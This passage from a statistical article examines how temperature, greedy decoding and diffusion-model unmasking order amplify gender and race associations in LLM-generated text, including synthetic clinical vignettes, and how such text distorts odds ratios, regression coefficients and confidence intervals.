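log-odds(share of stories about women) = a + s × log-odds(model's own probability)

If the decoding rule leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the slope s is 1 and the shift a is 0. A slope of 2 means the rule doubles every difference in log-odds between occupations, as T = 0.5 does for a single choice between two words. Because the line compares the output with the model's own probabilities, s − 1 reflects only the decoding rule's effect on these differences.

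At a temperature of 0.5 and top-p of 0.9, LLaDA's default rule gave a slope of 1.80 and Dream's equivalent gave 2.97. Greedy decoding gave steeper slopes, 2.17 for LLaDA and 3.48 for Dream. The decoding rules steepened associations the models had already learned. The models' own probabilities followed the real share of women in each occupation fairly closely, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.76 against US labour statistics.

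Part of the steepness is specific to diffusion models. LLaDA's default rule draws a word for every blank, keeps the words with the highest probabilities and discards the rest. If LLaDA draws the less likely pronoun, it will probably discard it and draw again later. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the likelier pronoun by about 2.3, so a pronoun with a 40 percent chance would appear only 22 percent of the time. A one-line code change makes LLaDA choose which blank to fill before looking at the drawn word, which lowers its slope to 1.53.

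The modified rule is closer to decoding in an ordinary left-to-right model, where the position of the next word is fixed. For a single choice, the slope should equal 1/T. The table compares this prediction with LLaDA's slopes when the software filled two blanks per step and cut nothing off.

| Temperature | 1/T | Modified rule | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 1.81 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.44 | 1.80 |
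| 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.16 | 1.78 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.73 |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 1.43 |

Under the modified rule, the rough 1/T pattern holds except at the lowest temperature, where the slope falls well short of the prediction. One likely reason is that filling two blanks at once flattens the slopes somewhat. With one blank per step, the slope at T = 1 was 1.01. Another is that a story's gender depends on more than one word. In about 65 percent of LLaDA's stories, the probability of a female pronoun was already below 10 percent or above 90 percent by the time the software wrote the first one, so sharpening that choice could have little effect.

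Raising the temperature is not a practical fix here. At T = 1, text generated with the modified rule was barely readable, and 87 percent of the outputs contained stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. With the default rule, the text stayed readable, but the slope barely changed.

A slope cannot describe everything a decoding rule does. LLaDA gave a female manager a probability of 66 percent, yet only 21 percent of the manager stories written with the default rule featured a woman. Sharpening one choice can't turn a majority into a minority. Che and colleagues trace the reversal to the order of writing. The default rule fills in the most certain words first, and these words tended to steer the story toward a man before any pronoun appeared. To test this, the team began stories in either the default order or a random one, stopped just before the first gendered word, and finished them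 all in random order. For occupations the model considered balanced, 69 percent of the stories begun in the default order had a male main character, compared with 49 percent of those begun in random order.

Che and colleagues' fix is to choose the character's gender first. The software draws "she", "he" or "they" according to the model's own probabilities, starts the story with that pronoun, and generates the rest with the usual decoding rule. This brought the slopes down to 1.04 and 1.05, and at least 98 percent of the stories kept the chosen gender. The method also works with greedy decoding, because the only random step comes before the decoding rule is applied. When the software used a 50–50 target instead, the overall share of women came within 1.4 percentage points of half. Stating the gender in the prompt also met the target, but about 3 percent of those stories described the character's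 gender as unusual, compared with under 0.5 percent otherwise.

The method is limited for clinical text because someone has to decide in advance which choice matters, and the options have to be single words. It also reproduces whatever the model has learned. Che and colleagues give an example in which the decoding rule adds almost nothing to the error. When a person's pronoun is given as "xe" in the prompt, LLaDA's probabilities imply the wrong pronoun 96 percent of the time and its sampled text gets it wrong 95 percent of the time, so no choice of temperature would help.

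### Why recent results disagree

Five studies of social bias from 2025 and 2026 report mixed results on whether bias is greater at low temperature. If low temperature generally strengthened associations, they should find more bias at low settings. The five studies are a selection, and none concerns clinical text.

In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) asked four older models to write short programs that make decisions such as who is suited to a job. They counted a program as biased if its answer changed when only a characteristic such as gender or age changed. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had models choose between "he" and "she" for people in various roles. They tried several temperatures with one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

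Pandey and Chhetri (2026) gave seven models English sentences about Nepali society. They measured how often a model agreed more with a stereotype than with its opposite, and how often it completed a stereotype when given the start of the sentence. In *DIF*, Yin and Huang (2025) told models to answer mathematics questions as members of different demographic groups and compared the scores. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models questions with several equally good answers and looked for answers that came up too often.

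| Study | Measure | Higher temperature | Lower temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbi and colleagues, CodeLlama | Biased programs | 28.5% (T = 1) | 65.2% (T = 0.2) |
| Same, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Biased programs | 60.6% (T = 1) | 69.1% (T = 0.2) |
| Same, Claude 3 Haiku | Biased programs | 36.7% (T = 1) | 38.6% (T = 0.2) |
| Same, codechat-bison | Biased programs | 40.1% (T = 1) | 19.4% (T = 0.2) |
| Kumar and colleagues | Correlation with gender stereotypes, single sentence | Weaker (T = 0.7) | Stronger (T = 0.3) |
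| Same | Same, after another sentence | No pattern | No pattern |
| Pandey and Chhetri | Prefers the stereotype | 43% (T = 1) | 36% (T = 0) |
| Same | Stereotyped completions | 74.0% (T = 1) | 74.5% (T = 0) |
| Yin and Huang | Differences in test scores | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |
| Vo and colleagues | One answer too frequent | Less often | Most often at T = 0 |

A preference for likely outputs can produce the opposite results seen in CodeLlama and codechat-bison. At low temperature, the share of biased programs depends on how often the biased option is the most probable one, as with words in a mixed group of patients. In one example, a biased program has a probability of 0.40 for 65 percent of tasks and 0.07 for the rest. It is the most probable program in the first group because the remaining probability is split among many unbiased versions. Plain sampling then gives about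 28 percent biased programs, and greedy decoding gives 65 percent. If the probability is instead 0.90 for 19 percent of tasks and 0.28 for the others, where an unbiased program is more probable, plain sampling gives 40 percent and greedy decoding gives 19 percent. These numbers are invented to match the results, so they show only that one mechanism could explain both models.

Changing only the temperature more than doubled CodeLlama's bias rate, which is hard to reconcile with Rabbi and colleagues' conclusion that the bias is a property of the models' weights and not an artifact of sampling. Some of their figures for intermediate temperatures also look wrong. At T = 0.4, for example, they report that 21.8 percent of codechat-bison's programs were biased in some way but that 27.0 percent were biased by age, which is impossible if both percentages refer to the same programs. The figures for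 T = 1 and T = 0.2 do not have this problem.

#### Distributions that are already peaked

A decoding rule can exaggerate a preference only slightly if the model already puts nearly all its probability on one answer. When Vo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick at random from a short list of options, it picked its most frequent option 77 percent of the time on average. If those runs were close to plain sampling, greedy decoding could add at most 23 points. When asked for a random digit, the same model chose 7 about 70 percent of the time, instead of the 10 percent expected by chance. On that assumption, most of the excess would come from the model rather than the decoding rule.

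Vo and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's most frequent answer fell from 77 to 29 percent of responses when the conversation included its previous answers. Those answers change the prompt, and therefore the probabilities, so the improvement did not come from the decoding rule.

When distributions are peaked, the risk difference has much less room to grow than the odds ratio. If a word has a probability of 95 percent in one group and 5 percent in another, the risk difference can rise only from 90 points to 100, but T = 0.5 would square the odds ratio, from 361 to about 130,000. The effect of temperature on such a word might therefore seem negligible when reported in percentages but enormous when reported as an odds ratio.

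#### Measures that respond differently to temperature

Kumar and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare the model's use of female pronouns across roles with human stereotype ratings. For a single choice between two words, temperature changes the size of the gaps between roles but never the order of the roles. The correlation could therefore stay the same while the gap between "nurse" and "mechanic" doubled. The reported correlation did change, perhaps because of chance variation between samples or because Kumar and colleagues combined answers from two versions of each prompt. Because a rank correlation measures only order, the lack of a pattern in their longer prompts is little evidence about whether temperature changed the size of the gaps.

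In Pandey and Chhetri's agreement test, the model rated a stereotyped sentence and its opposite from 0 to 100. At T = 0, it rated the stereotype higher in 36 percent of pairs. Random variation in the ratings would move this share toward 50 percent, and at T = 1 it was 43 percent. Restricting the choice of tokens with top-p, which also reduces variation, lowered the share again. The result therefore fits the usual effect of mode-seeking decoding, which makes a minority outcome rarer. It looks like the opposite of amplification because the stereotype was the minority outcome in this test.

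The nearly constant rate of stereotyped completions is weak evidence that temperature has no effect, because the reported figures conflict. Pandey and Chhetri say they counted a completion as stereotyped only if its similarity to the stereotyped sentence was above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 74 percent of completions passed that test, the average similarity would have to be at least 0.52, but they report about 0.22, so either the threshold or one of the averages must be wrong.

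In their mathematics test, Yin and Huang drew three answers to each question and kept the most common one. With two possible answers, this turns a 60 percent chance of the likelier answer into 65 percent, so even their results at T = 1 include some preference for the most likely answer. Their bias score also averages the absolute differences in accuracy between groups, and random errors can only raise such an average. At higher temperatures, extra noise could therefore raise the score even while any real difference between groups shrank. Yin and Huang say that the scores became noisy, and they call for more research before anyone draws a stronger conclusion. The test also measures how many sums the model gets right, which is very different from how often it uses a word.

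#### Averages that hide opposite shifts

Many studies report one overall rate for all their prompts. This can hide amplification completely, because a mode-seeking rule raises the rate for some prompts and lowers it for others. In Che and colleagues' results for LLaDA, greedy decoding exaggerated the differences between occupations more than filling the blanks in random order did, with a slope of 2.17 compared with 1.49. But greedy decoding looks fairer by the overall share of women, which was 12 points away from one half, compared with 18 for random order.

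The same problem affects Che and colleagues' one test of an ordinary left-to-right model. Qwen2.5-7B produced stories with a female main character 78.6 percent of the time under plain sampling and 81.7 percent under greedy decoding. The researchers contrast this small change with the much larger effects in the diffusion models. But greedy decoding produces the same story every time for a given prompt, so each prompt's share of stories with a female main character must be either 0 or 100 percent. The 81.7 percent is an average of those values across prompts.

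The overall share of women in the stories doesn't show how much greedy decoding changed the share for each occupation. Suppose that under plain sampling, women appeared in 90 percent of the stories for 49 of the 60 occupations and in 28 percent for the other 11, giving an overall share of 78.6 percent. Greedy decoding would raise the overall share to 81.7 percent, exactly as Che and colleagues observed, while widening the gap between the two sets of occupations from 62 points to 100. But Qwen's probabilities may instead have been close to 0 or 1 for almost every occupation from the start, in which case greedy decoding changed very little. A slope across occupations, like the ones for LLaDA and Dream, could distinguish between these possibilities.

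## What studies of generated clinical text show

Lee's network wrote complaints for patients whose age and sex were already in the record. Many later studies instead name a condition and have the model invent a patient. For example, researchers repeatedly ask for a typical case of rheumatoid arthritis, get patients with an age, a sex and often a race, and count how many are women.

The odds ratio works for both tasks because it comes out the same whichever characteristic one treats as the outcome. Suppose that 100 real notes mention arthritis and 100 mention migraine, and that 75 of the arthritis notes and 60 of the migraine notes are about women (the numbers are illustrative). The odds of "arthritis" rather than "migraine" are 75/60 for women and 25/40 for men, an odds ratio of 2. The odds of being a woman are 75/25 for arthritis and 60/40 for migraine, which is also an odds ratio of 2.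 For a single choice between two options, T = 0.5 squares it to 4 in either task, but the percentages can look very different:

| Decoding rule | Notes with "arthritis", women and men | Invented patients who are women, arthritis and migraine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 56% and 38% | 75% and 60% |
| T = 0.5 | 61% and 28% | 90% and 69% |
| Greedy | 100% and 0% | 100% and 100% |

Greedy decoding produces the strongest possible association when the model writes the condition, but no association when it invents the patient. A result from one task therefore does not apply to the other, even for the same model and disease.

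### Patients invented for a condition

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, for short descriptions of patients with each of 18 conditions. For each condition, they ran ten prompts 100 times each at a temperature of 0.7 and compared the patients' demographics with published US figures. Of the 935 rheumatoid arthritis patients whose gender the text stated, 911 (97 percent) were women.

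Zack and colleagues show the real share of women only in a chart. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, give it as about 66 percent, citing a 1980 study from Rochester, Minnesota. We can estimate how much of the excess could come from the temperature by assuming that the model settled the patient's sex in a single choice between two words. In that case, T = 0.7 raised the odds to the power 1/0.7, and raising them to the power 0.7 undoes this. The odds in the generated text are 911/24 = 38, and 38 to the power 0.7 is 12.8, so sampling at T = 1 would have produced about 93 percent women. (Starting from the rounded 97 percent gives 92.) The table shows the same calculation for two other conditions, using real shares that Ahsan and colleagues also cite.

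| Condition | Women, real patients | Women, GPT-4 at T = 0.7 | Women, implied for plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 66% | 97% | 93% |
| Multiple sclerosis | 76% | 96% | 90% |
| Sarcoidosis | 64% | 84% | 76% |

For rheumatoid arthritis, temperature would account for about 5 of the 31 excess percentage points, or 37 percent of the excess in log-odds, and the model's own probabilities would account for the rest. In other US data, the real share is nearer 74 percent, which would reduce the excess to 23 points but would not change the 5 points from temperature.

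Even 5 points may be too many, because the calculation treats all ten prompts as alike. If all 24 men came from one prompt and the other nine almost always produced women, plain sampling would also have produced nearly 97 percent women. On the other hand, a vignette may establish the patient's sex over several words, such as a first name followed by a pronoun, in which case the simple power rule doesn't apply.

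Zack and colleagues also tried temperatures from 0 to 1 and report that they "did not substantially affect results", with the figures in an appendix. One would expect little effect for rheumatoid arthritis, because the share of women could rise only from about 93 percent to 100. For sarcoidosis, the same rule predicts a rise from 76 percent to 100, which would be harder to overlook.

Newer models did no better. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which both write out their reasoning before they answer. They generated 36,000 vignettes for the same 18 conditions, told the models that the patients were in the US, and compared the results with the same US figures. The article's main text doesn't give the decoding settings.

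| Result | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions with gender shares off by more than 20 points | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Conditions with any racial group off by more than 20 points | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Median excess of Black patients | 15 points | 44 points | 31 points |

The wording of these vignettes varied a lot. Fewer than 0.1 percent of the pairs that Docking and colleagues compared were near-duplicates, so a check for repetitive text would not have detected any skew in the patients' race or sex.

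They also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 vignettes and found that it included remarks about which groups a disease is "more prevalent in", without any figures. The sample is small, but it suggests another way a model could end up with the most common patient. Once the reasoning includes a remark that a disease is more common in women, "woman" may be almost certain in the vignette that follows, at any temperature. This exaggeration would also appear under plain sampling, so it would be due to the model rather than the decoding method.

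Open-weight models skew whole synthetic health records in a similar way, and larger models often skew them more. In sets of 1,000 hypertension records, Qwen-1.8B generated 468 records of men, Qwen-7B 926 and Qwen-14B 973, although men make up about 52 percent of US patients with hypertension. For rheumatoid arthritis, the same models generated 694, 963 and 987 records of women. If the models used the same decoding settings, the increase in skew must come from their probabilities.

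#### French cases generated close to plain sampling

Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues (2025), in *Women do not have heart attacks!*, used a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9, specifically to stay near the models' natural distribution. They trained seven open models further on 2,048 real French clinical cases, split almost evenly between men and women. Each model then wrote cases for ten conditions from a list of symptoms and test results. A third of the 21,000 prompts gave no gender. Those prompts produced 64 percent male patients and 34 percent female ones, and the rest were unclear. (The software that read the gender from French grammar agreed with a human reader on 98 percent of a sample of 350 cases.)

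Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes at most 10 percent of the probability at any step. If a single word determines the patient's gender, this setting can therefore change the share of men by at most 10 points. For heart attacks, the models produced 8.1 men per woman, or 89 percent men, so sampling without top-p would have produced at least 79 percent. The real share in France is about 60 percent, so under the single-word assumption, most of the excess must come from the models. The GPT-4 figures do not allow as firm a conclusion.

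The French results also show why a skew toward men differs from a stronger link between men and a disease. The real figures below come from a French hospital information system or, where that system had too few patients, from the literature.

| Condition | Men per woman, real | Men per woman, generated |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| COVID-19 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Colon cancer | 1.0 | 3.2 |
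| Sickle-cell anaemia | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| Bladder cancer | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Depression | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Breast cancer | 0.007 | 0.12 |

The generated cases include too many men for all seven conditions. Dividing one row by another gives the odds ratio between two conditions, and some of these ratios grow while others shrink. The ratio between heart attack and depression rises from 3.0 in real patients to 4.5 in the generated cases, but the ratio between heart attack and sickle-cell anaemia falls from 1.7 to about 1.2. Breast cancer's link to women also weakens, from about 142 women per man to about 8. Comparing each condition only with its own prevalence would show a male bias in every row but not these differences.

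In the other two thirds of the prompts, Ducel and colleagues stated the patient's gender, and the models contradicted it or left it ambiguous in about 12 percent of cases. For breast cancer, they did so in 24 percent of cases, mostly by writing about a woman when the prompt specified a man. Grouping word counts by the gender in the prompt would therefore put some notes in the wrong group.

### Reading the model's probabilities directly

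Researchers can examine an open model's word probabilities directly, without applying a decoding rule. Ahsan and colleagues first repeated the vignette test with OLMo-7B-Instruct, which described 98 percent of sarcoidosis patients and 94 percent of multiple sclerosis patients as women. They then told the model to begin its answer with "Gender:" and recorded the probability that the next word would be "Male". This setup is about as close as a vignette can get to a single choice between two words.

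The researchers used the setup to find where the model stores information about a patient's sex. They copied some of the model's internal values from the sentence "The patient is Male" into its processing of a vignette prompt. At a temperature of 0.7, a strong enough version of this change made every generated patient male. The temperature stayed the same, so the change inside the model was responsible. The setup could also measure the decoder's contribution by comparing the model's probability of "Male" with the share of men in text generated at each temperature.

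In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) had language models score sentences of the form "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America" for 89 diseases. For 15 diseases with official US figures, they compared each model's ranking of the groups with the real ranking. On a scale from −1 to 1, no model's average agreement exceeded 0.35. For all 89 diseases, Llama 2 70B ranked White patients first in French and Black patients first in Spanish. If a model's vignettes followed such scores, greedy decoding would give every patient the same race and erase every link between race and disease. This is a guess, because a model may not choose a patient the way it scores a general statement.

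Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, studied the other task, predicting words about a patient whose group the text states. ClinicalBERT is a model trained on US hospital notes that predicts blanked-out words. Soetan inserted eight combinations of race and sex into 98 real sentences and compared the probabilities of words such as "agreed" and "requested" with their probabilities for White men. Both words were less probable for Black patients. Of 32 significant differences, 21 were in the opposite direction from the word counts in the training notes.

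Soetan calls this bias amplification, although a difference that points the other way reverses the association rather than strengthening it. The details are also questionable, because the paper reports 17 significant findings in one place and 32 in another, and compares the model's probability for "requested" with the notes' count for "requesting". Still, no decoding rule was involved, so any real reversal would have to come from the model.

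### The same vignettes at three temperatures

Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, varied the temperature. Clinicians wrote 50 vignettes covering 44 specialties, in which the patient's sex should make no difference to the initial diagnosis. In the first experiment, the vignettes left out the patient's sex, and four models had to answer "male" or "female". Each model answered ten times per vignette at each temperature, so each cell of the table below covers 500 answers.

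| Model | Labelled female, T = 1.0 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 60% | 61% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38% | 37% | 36% |

Temperature had no main effect on the share labelled female (p = 0.95). Tsintsiper and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from what the models have learned and is not an artifact of sampling. They are right that the models have learned a bias, since GPT-4o mini still labelled 72 percent of the answers female at T = 1, where the sampling was presumably close to plain. But the result does not rule out an effect of sampling, because an overall share can hide growing gaps between prompts, as it did in Che and colleagues' stories about occupations.

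Suppose a model gives "female" a probability of 80 percent for 30 of the vignettes and 25 percent for the other 20:

| Temperature | 30 vignettes | 20 vignettes | All 50 | Vignettes with ten identical answers, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80% | 25% | 58% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 10% | 60% | 23 |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 0.4% | 60% | 49 |

The total changes by two points, within the margin of error of about four points for 500 answers. But the odds ratio between the two sets of vignettes rises from 12 to about 250,000, and almost every vignette ends up with a fixed sex.

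If GPT-4o mini had given "female" a 72 percent probability on every vignette, the share would have risen to 87 percent at T = 0.5 and 99 percent at T = 0.2. The share stayed flat, so the probabilities must have differed a lot between vignettes. They may have been moderate and spread out, as in the example, or already so close to 0 or 100 percent that changing the temperature had almost no effect. The second explanation is somewhat more likely because the shares were this steady in four models, but the totals alone cannot confirm it.

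Tsintsiper and colleagues report results by specialty only for T = 0.5. At that setting, all four models labelled every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology answer female and every cardiology and urology answer male. The paper's discussion section contradicts this by listing cardiology among the specialties often labelled female. Each model gave 20 answers for a specialty with two vignettes. A model that assigns "female" a probability of 90 percent would produce 20 identical answers about 78 percent of the time at T = 0.5, but only 12 percent at T = 1. Unanimous answers at T = 0.5 are therefore weak evidence that a model assigned one label a probability close to 100 percent.

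Temperature, however, is unlikely to explain the whole pattern in psychiatry. Tsintsiper and colleagues point out that depression and anxiety are at most about twice as common in women. At T = 0.5, two-to-one odds would become four-to-one, so a model would answer "female" 80 percent of the time and would give that answer 20 times in a row only about 1 percent of the time. The models had probably learned a stronger link than the real one, which temperature then strengthened further.

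In a second experiment, the models could also decline to answer. GPT-4o mini declined every time, and the others declined 57 to 84 percent of the time. These rates again barely changed with temperature, though, as before, the totals could hide shifts between vignettes.

### Diagnosis lists for men and women

In the third experiment, Tsintsiper and colleagues gave the models a male and a female version of each vignette and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. For each version, they combined ten lists into one by taking the five diagnoses with the best median ranks. They measured overlap between the male and female lists with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of diagnoses on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two five-item lists that share four diagnoses score 4/6, or 0.67.

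| Model | Male–female overlap, T = 0.2 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o mini's lists for men and women shared roughly 4.3 of five diagnoses at the lowest temperature and 3.3 at the highest. Higher temperature appears to make the models treat men and women more differently, whereas sharpening would increase the difference at lower temperatures. Tsintsiper and colleagues write that sampling variability amplified the differences between the sexes.

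But higher temperature makes any two lists differ more, including two lists for the same woman. Isolating the effect of sex requires comparing the male–female overlap with the overlap between two separately generated lists for patients of the same sex. If the same-sex overlap for GPT-4o mini were 0.95 at T = 0.2 and 0.52 at T = 1, the patient's sex would account for a drop of 0.19 at the low temperature and only 0.02 at the high one. The effect of sex would then shrink as temperature rose, even though the male–female overlap fell. The study has no same-sex comparison, so its results are consistent with the effect of sex either shrinking or growing at higher temperatures.

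Zack and colleagues avoided this problem in a similar test by comparing the ranks of single diagnoses over 25 repeats per prompt. In a case of a blood clot in the lung, GPT-4 ranked panic and anxiety disorder higher for women than for men (average rank 7.5 against 8.6), a difference far larger than chance variation between repeats would explain. They used only one temperature, so the comparison does not show whether the decoding rule widened the difference.

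### Designs that can isolate the decoding rule

The table sorts the studies by whether they varied only the decoding rule or recorded the model's own probabilities, and by whether their results can be broken down by vignette or condition.

| Study | Decoding settings | Reference | Can it isolate the decoding rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zack and colleagues | T = 0.7, with checks from 0 to 1 | US prevalence | Only through the checks |
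| Docking and colleagues | Not in the main text | US prevalence | No |
| Ducel and colleagues | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | French prevalence | No, but it limits the rule's possible effect |
| Ahsan and colleagues | T = 0.7, plus direct probabilities | US prevalence | Yes, if one compares the two |
| Chen and colleagues (*Cross-Care*) | None | Training text and US prevalence | No, it measures only the model |
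| Soetan | None | Training notes | No, it measures only the model |
| Tsintsiper and colleagues | T = 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 | An even split between the sexes | Yes, if one counts by vignette |

None of these studies compares a word's odds ratio between patient groups across decoding rules, which Lee's work on "fall" also did not do. Tsintsiper and colleagues came closest, with 6,000 one-word answers at three temperatures. A simple first test would be to count how many of the 50 vignettes received ten identical answers at each temperature. If that number rose steeply as the temperature fell, lower temperatures were sharpening the answer distributions even though the totals stayed flat. If it was already near 50 at T = 1, the models were already putting nearly all their probability on one answer per vignette before the decoding rule was applied.

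## What goes wrong in statistical analysis

People often analyse generated notes as if they were a sample of real ones. If a mode-seeking decoding rule produced the notes, the word frequencies used in the analysis are wrong, and generating more notes does not correct them.

### Biased odds ratios and regression coefficients

An association measured in real notes gives an idea of how large the bias could be. In *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025) studied 18,646 patients who gave birth at two hospitals in the northeastern United States. They used a classifier to look for stigmatizing language, such as sentences that call a patient difficult or cast doubt on her account, and found it in the notes of 54.9 percent of Black patients and 46.7 percent of White patients. After adjustment for age, marital status, insurance and preferred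 language, Black patients had 22 percent higher odds of such language (odds ratio 1.22, 95% interval 1.09 to 1.37).

If a model learned this association exactly, and stigmatizing language depended on a single choice between two wordings, sampling at T = 0.5 would square the odds ratio, giving 1.49. Black patients would then appear to have 49 percent higher odds of being described in stigmatizing language. The same rule would change the raw percentages to 59.7 and 43.4, widening the gap from 8.2 points to 16.3.

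This only illustrates the formula. Hulchafo and colleagues counted a patient if the classifier flagged any sentence in any of her notes, and patients had about 11 notes each, so the result depends on many word choices. If neutral wording is more probable for most of those choices, a low temperature could remove nearly all the stigmatizing language for both groups and hide a real disparity.

Regression coefficients have the same problem, because a coefficient in a logistic regression is the logarithm of an odds ratio. Suppose the log-odds that a real note contains a word are

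b_0 + b_1 × age + b_2 × sex

For a choice between two wordings, sampling at temperature T divides this whole expression by T, so T = 0.5 doubles every coefficient. The ratio of b_1 to b_2 stays the same, so the results could look plausible to someone who knows from other work which factor matters more. If the regression leaves out something that affects the wording, the coefficients no longer scale by exactly 1/T, because the odds ratio is noncollapsible.

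With greedy decoding, the regression can fail. If "weakness" appears in every older patient's note and in no younger patient's, the coefficient for age has no finite estimate. An analyst might instead use the word as an explanatory variable, for example to adjust for frailty when comparing admission rates between the age groups. But the word and the age group then contain the same information, so no regression can separate their effects. If two explanatory variables are nearly interchangeable, small errors in the data can still become large errors in the coefficients, as Hou and Wang (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*.

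Hou and Wang review research in which language models answer surveys in place of people. They cite a 2024 study by Bisbee and others in which 48 percent of the regression coefficients from generated answers differed significantly from the human ones, although the average answers were fairly close. Hou and Wang also compared 2,256 experimental effects estimated by GPT-4 with the effects in real people. GPT-4's effect was larger 68 percent of the time in psychology and management experiments, but only 53 percent in US survey experiments, which is indistinguishable from half. These comparisons show that generated data can distort coefficients, but they don't show how much temperature contributes, because none of them isolates the decoding rule.

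### Narrow intervals around the wrong value

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95 percent of repeated studies. Suppose the true odds ratio is 1.5, the model has learned it exactly, and someone generates notes at T = 0.8, which most users would consider a mild setting. For a choice between two wordings, the odds ratio in the generated text is 1.5^(1/0.8) = 1.66. On the logarithmic scale, the bias is log(1.66/1.5) = 0.101. Hou and Wang give a formula for how often the interval still contains the true value:

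coverage = Φ(1.96 − c) − Φ(−1.96 − c), where c = bias / standard error

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Halving the standard error from 0.05 to 0.025 raises c from 2.03 to 4.05 and lowers the coverage from about 47 percent to about 2 percent. The table shows how many notes each standard error requires if the word appears in 50 percent of one group's real notes and 40 percent of the other's.

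| Generated notes per group | Standard error (log scale) | Typical 95% interval | How often it contains 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 1.39 to 1.98 | 80% |
| 3,300 | 0.050 | 1.51 to 1.83 | 47% |
| 13,200 | 0.025 | 1.58 to 1.74 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 1.63 to 1.69 | almost never |

More notes make the interval narrower, but it stays centred on 1.66. An analyst studying real patients rarely has enough data for a bias this small to matter so much, but one using generated notes can easily produce 100,000 of them.

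Hou and Wang find the same pattern for a single percentage. If 45 percent of people would give a particular answer and a model gives it 50 percent of the time, the confidence interval contains the true figure in 81 percent of studies with 100 generated answers, but only 11 percent of studies with 1,000.

Confidence intervals from synthetic data can fail even when decoding adds no bias, because the generator learned from a limited sample of real records. Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in tabular data rather than text in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*. In one test, they repeatedly drew 5,000 people from a census dataset, trained a generator on them, such as Synthpop (a statistical program) or CTGAN (a neural network), and produced a synthetic dataset of the same size. They checked how often the 95% intervals contained the true values.

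| Data | Mean age | Mean age, corrected | Effect of age on income | Effect of age on income, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real samples | 95.5% | – | 98.0% | – |
| Synthpop | 83.5% | 95.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| CTGAN | 12.2% | 13.2% | 59.4% | 77.2% |

In 2016, Raab and others proposed a correction that multiplies the standard error by √(1 + m/n), where m is the number of synthetic records and n the number of real ones. The correction was enough for Synthpop's estimates of mean age but made almost no difference for CTGAN's. CTGAN's estimates were only 1.6 percent too low on average, but they varied so much between training runs that the usual standard error was 94 percent too small.

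Decruyenaere and colleagues did not test language models, but they expect them to have the same problem. Developers tune a generator to do well on one criterion, such as prediction error, and this cannot guarantee accuracy for every statistic someone might later calculate. Raab's correction would only partly help with low-temperature text, because the corrected interval would still have the wrong centre. It would, however, stop narrowing if the synthetic sample grew while the real sample stayed the same size. In the odds ratio example, if the real sample had a standard error of 0.05, coverage would level off just below one half instead of falling toward zero.

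Mixing generated notes with real ones does not solve the problem either. According to *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, naive pooling often leads to "greatly biased estimates". If an analyst adds 9,000 notes generated at T = 0.8 to 1,000 real ones in each group, the odds ratio is about 1.64, nearly as far from 1.5 as with generated notes alone. Several newer methods use real data to estimate or limit the error, including those in *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024), *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) and *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026).

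### Errors that differ between groups

A generated note can be treated as an error-prone measurement of whether the real note contains a word. If the error rates are the same for both patient groups, the groups usually look more alike than they are. If the error rates differ, they can bias the comparison in either direction.

Greedy decoding makes errors of the second kind. In the earlier example of mixed groups, when the real note contains "fall", the greedy version also contains it for 86 percent of the older patients but 50 percent of the younger ones. When the real note lacks the word, greedy decoding wrongly adds it for 2.2 percent of the older patients and 0.4 percent of the younger ones. Both differences strengthen the link between falls and old age.

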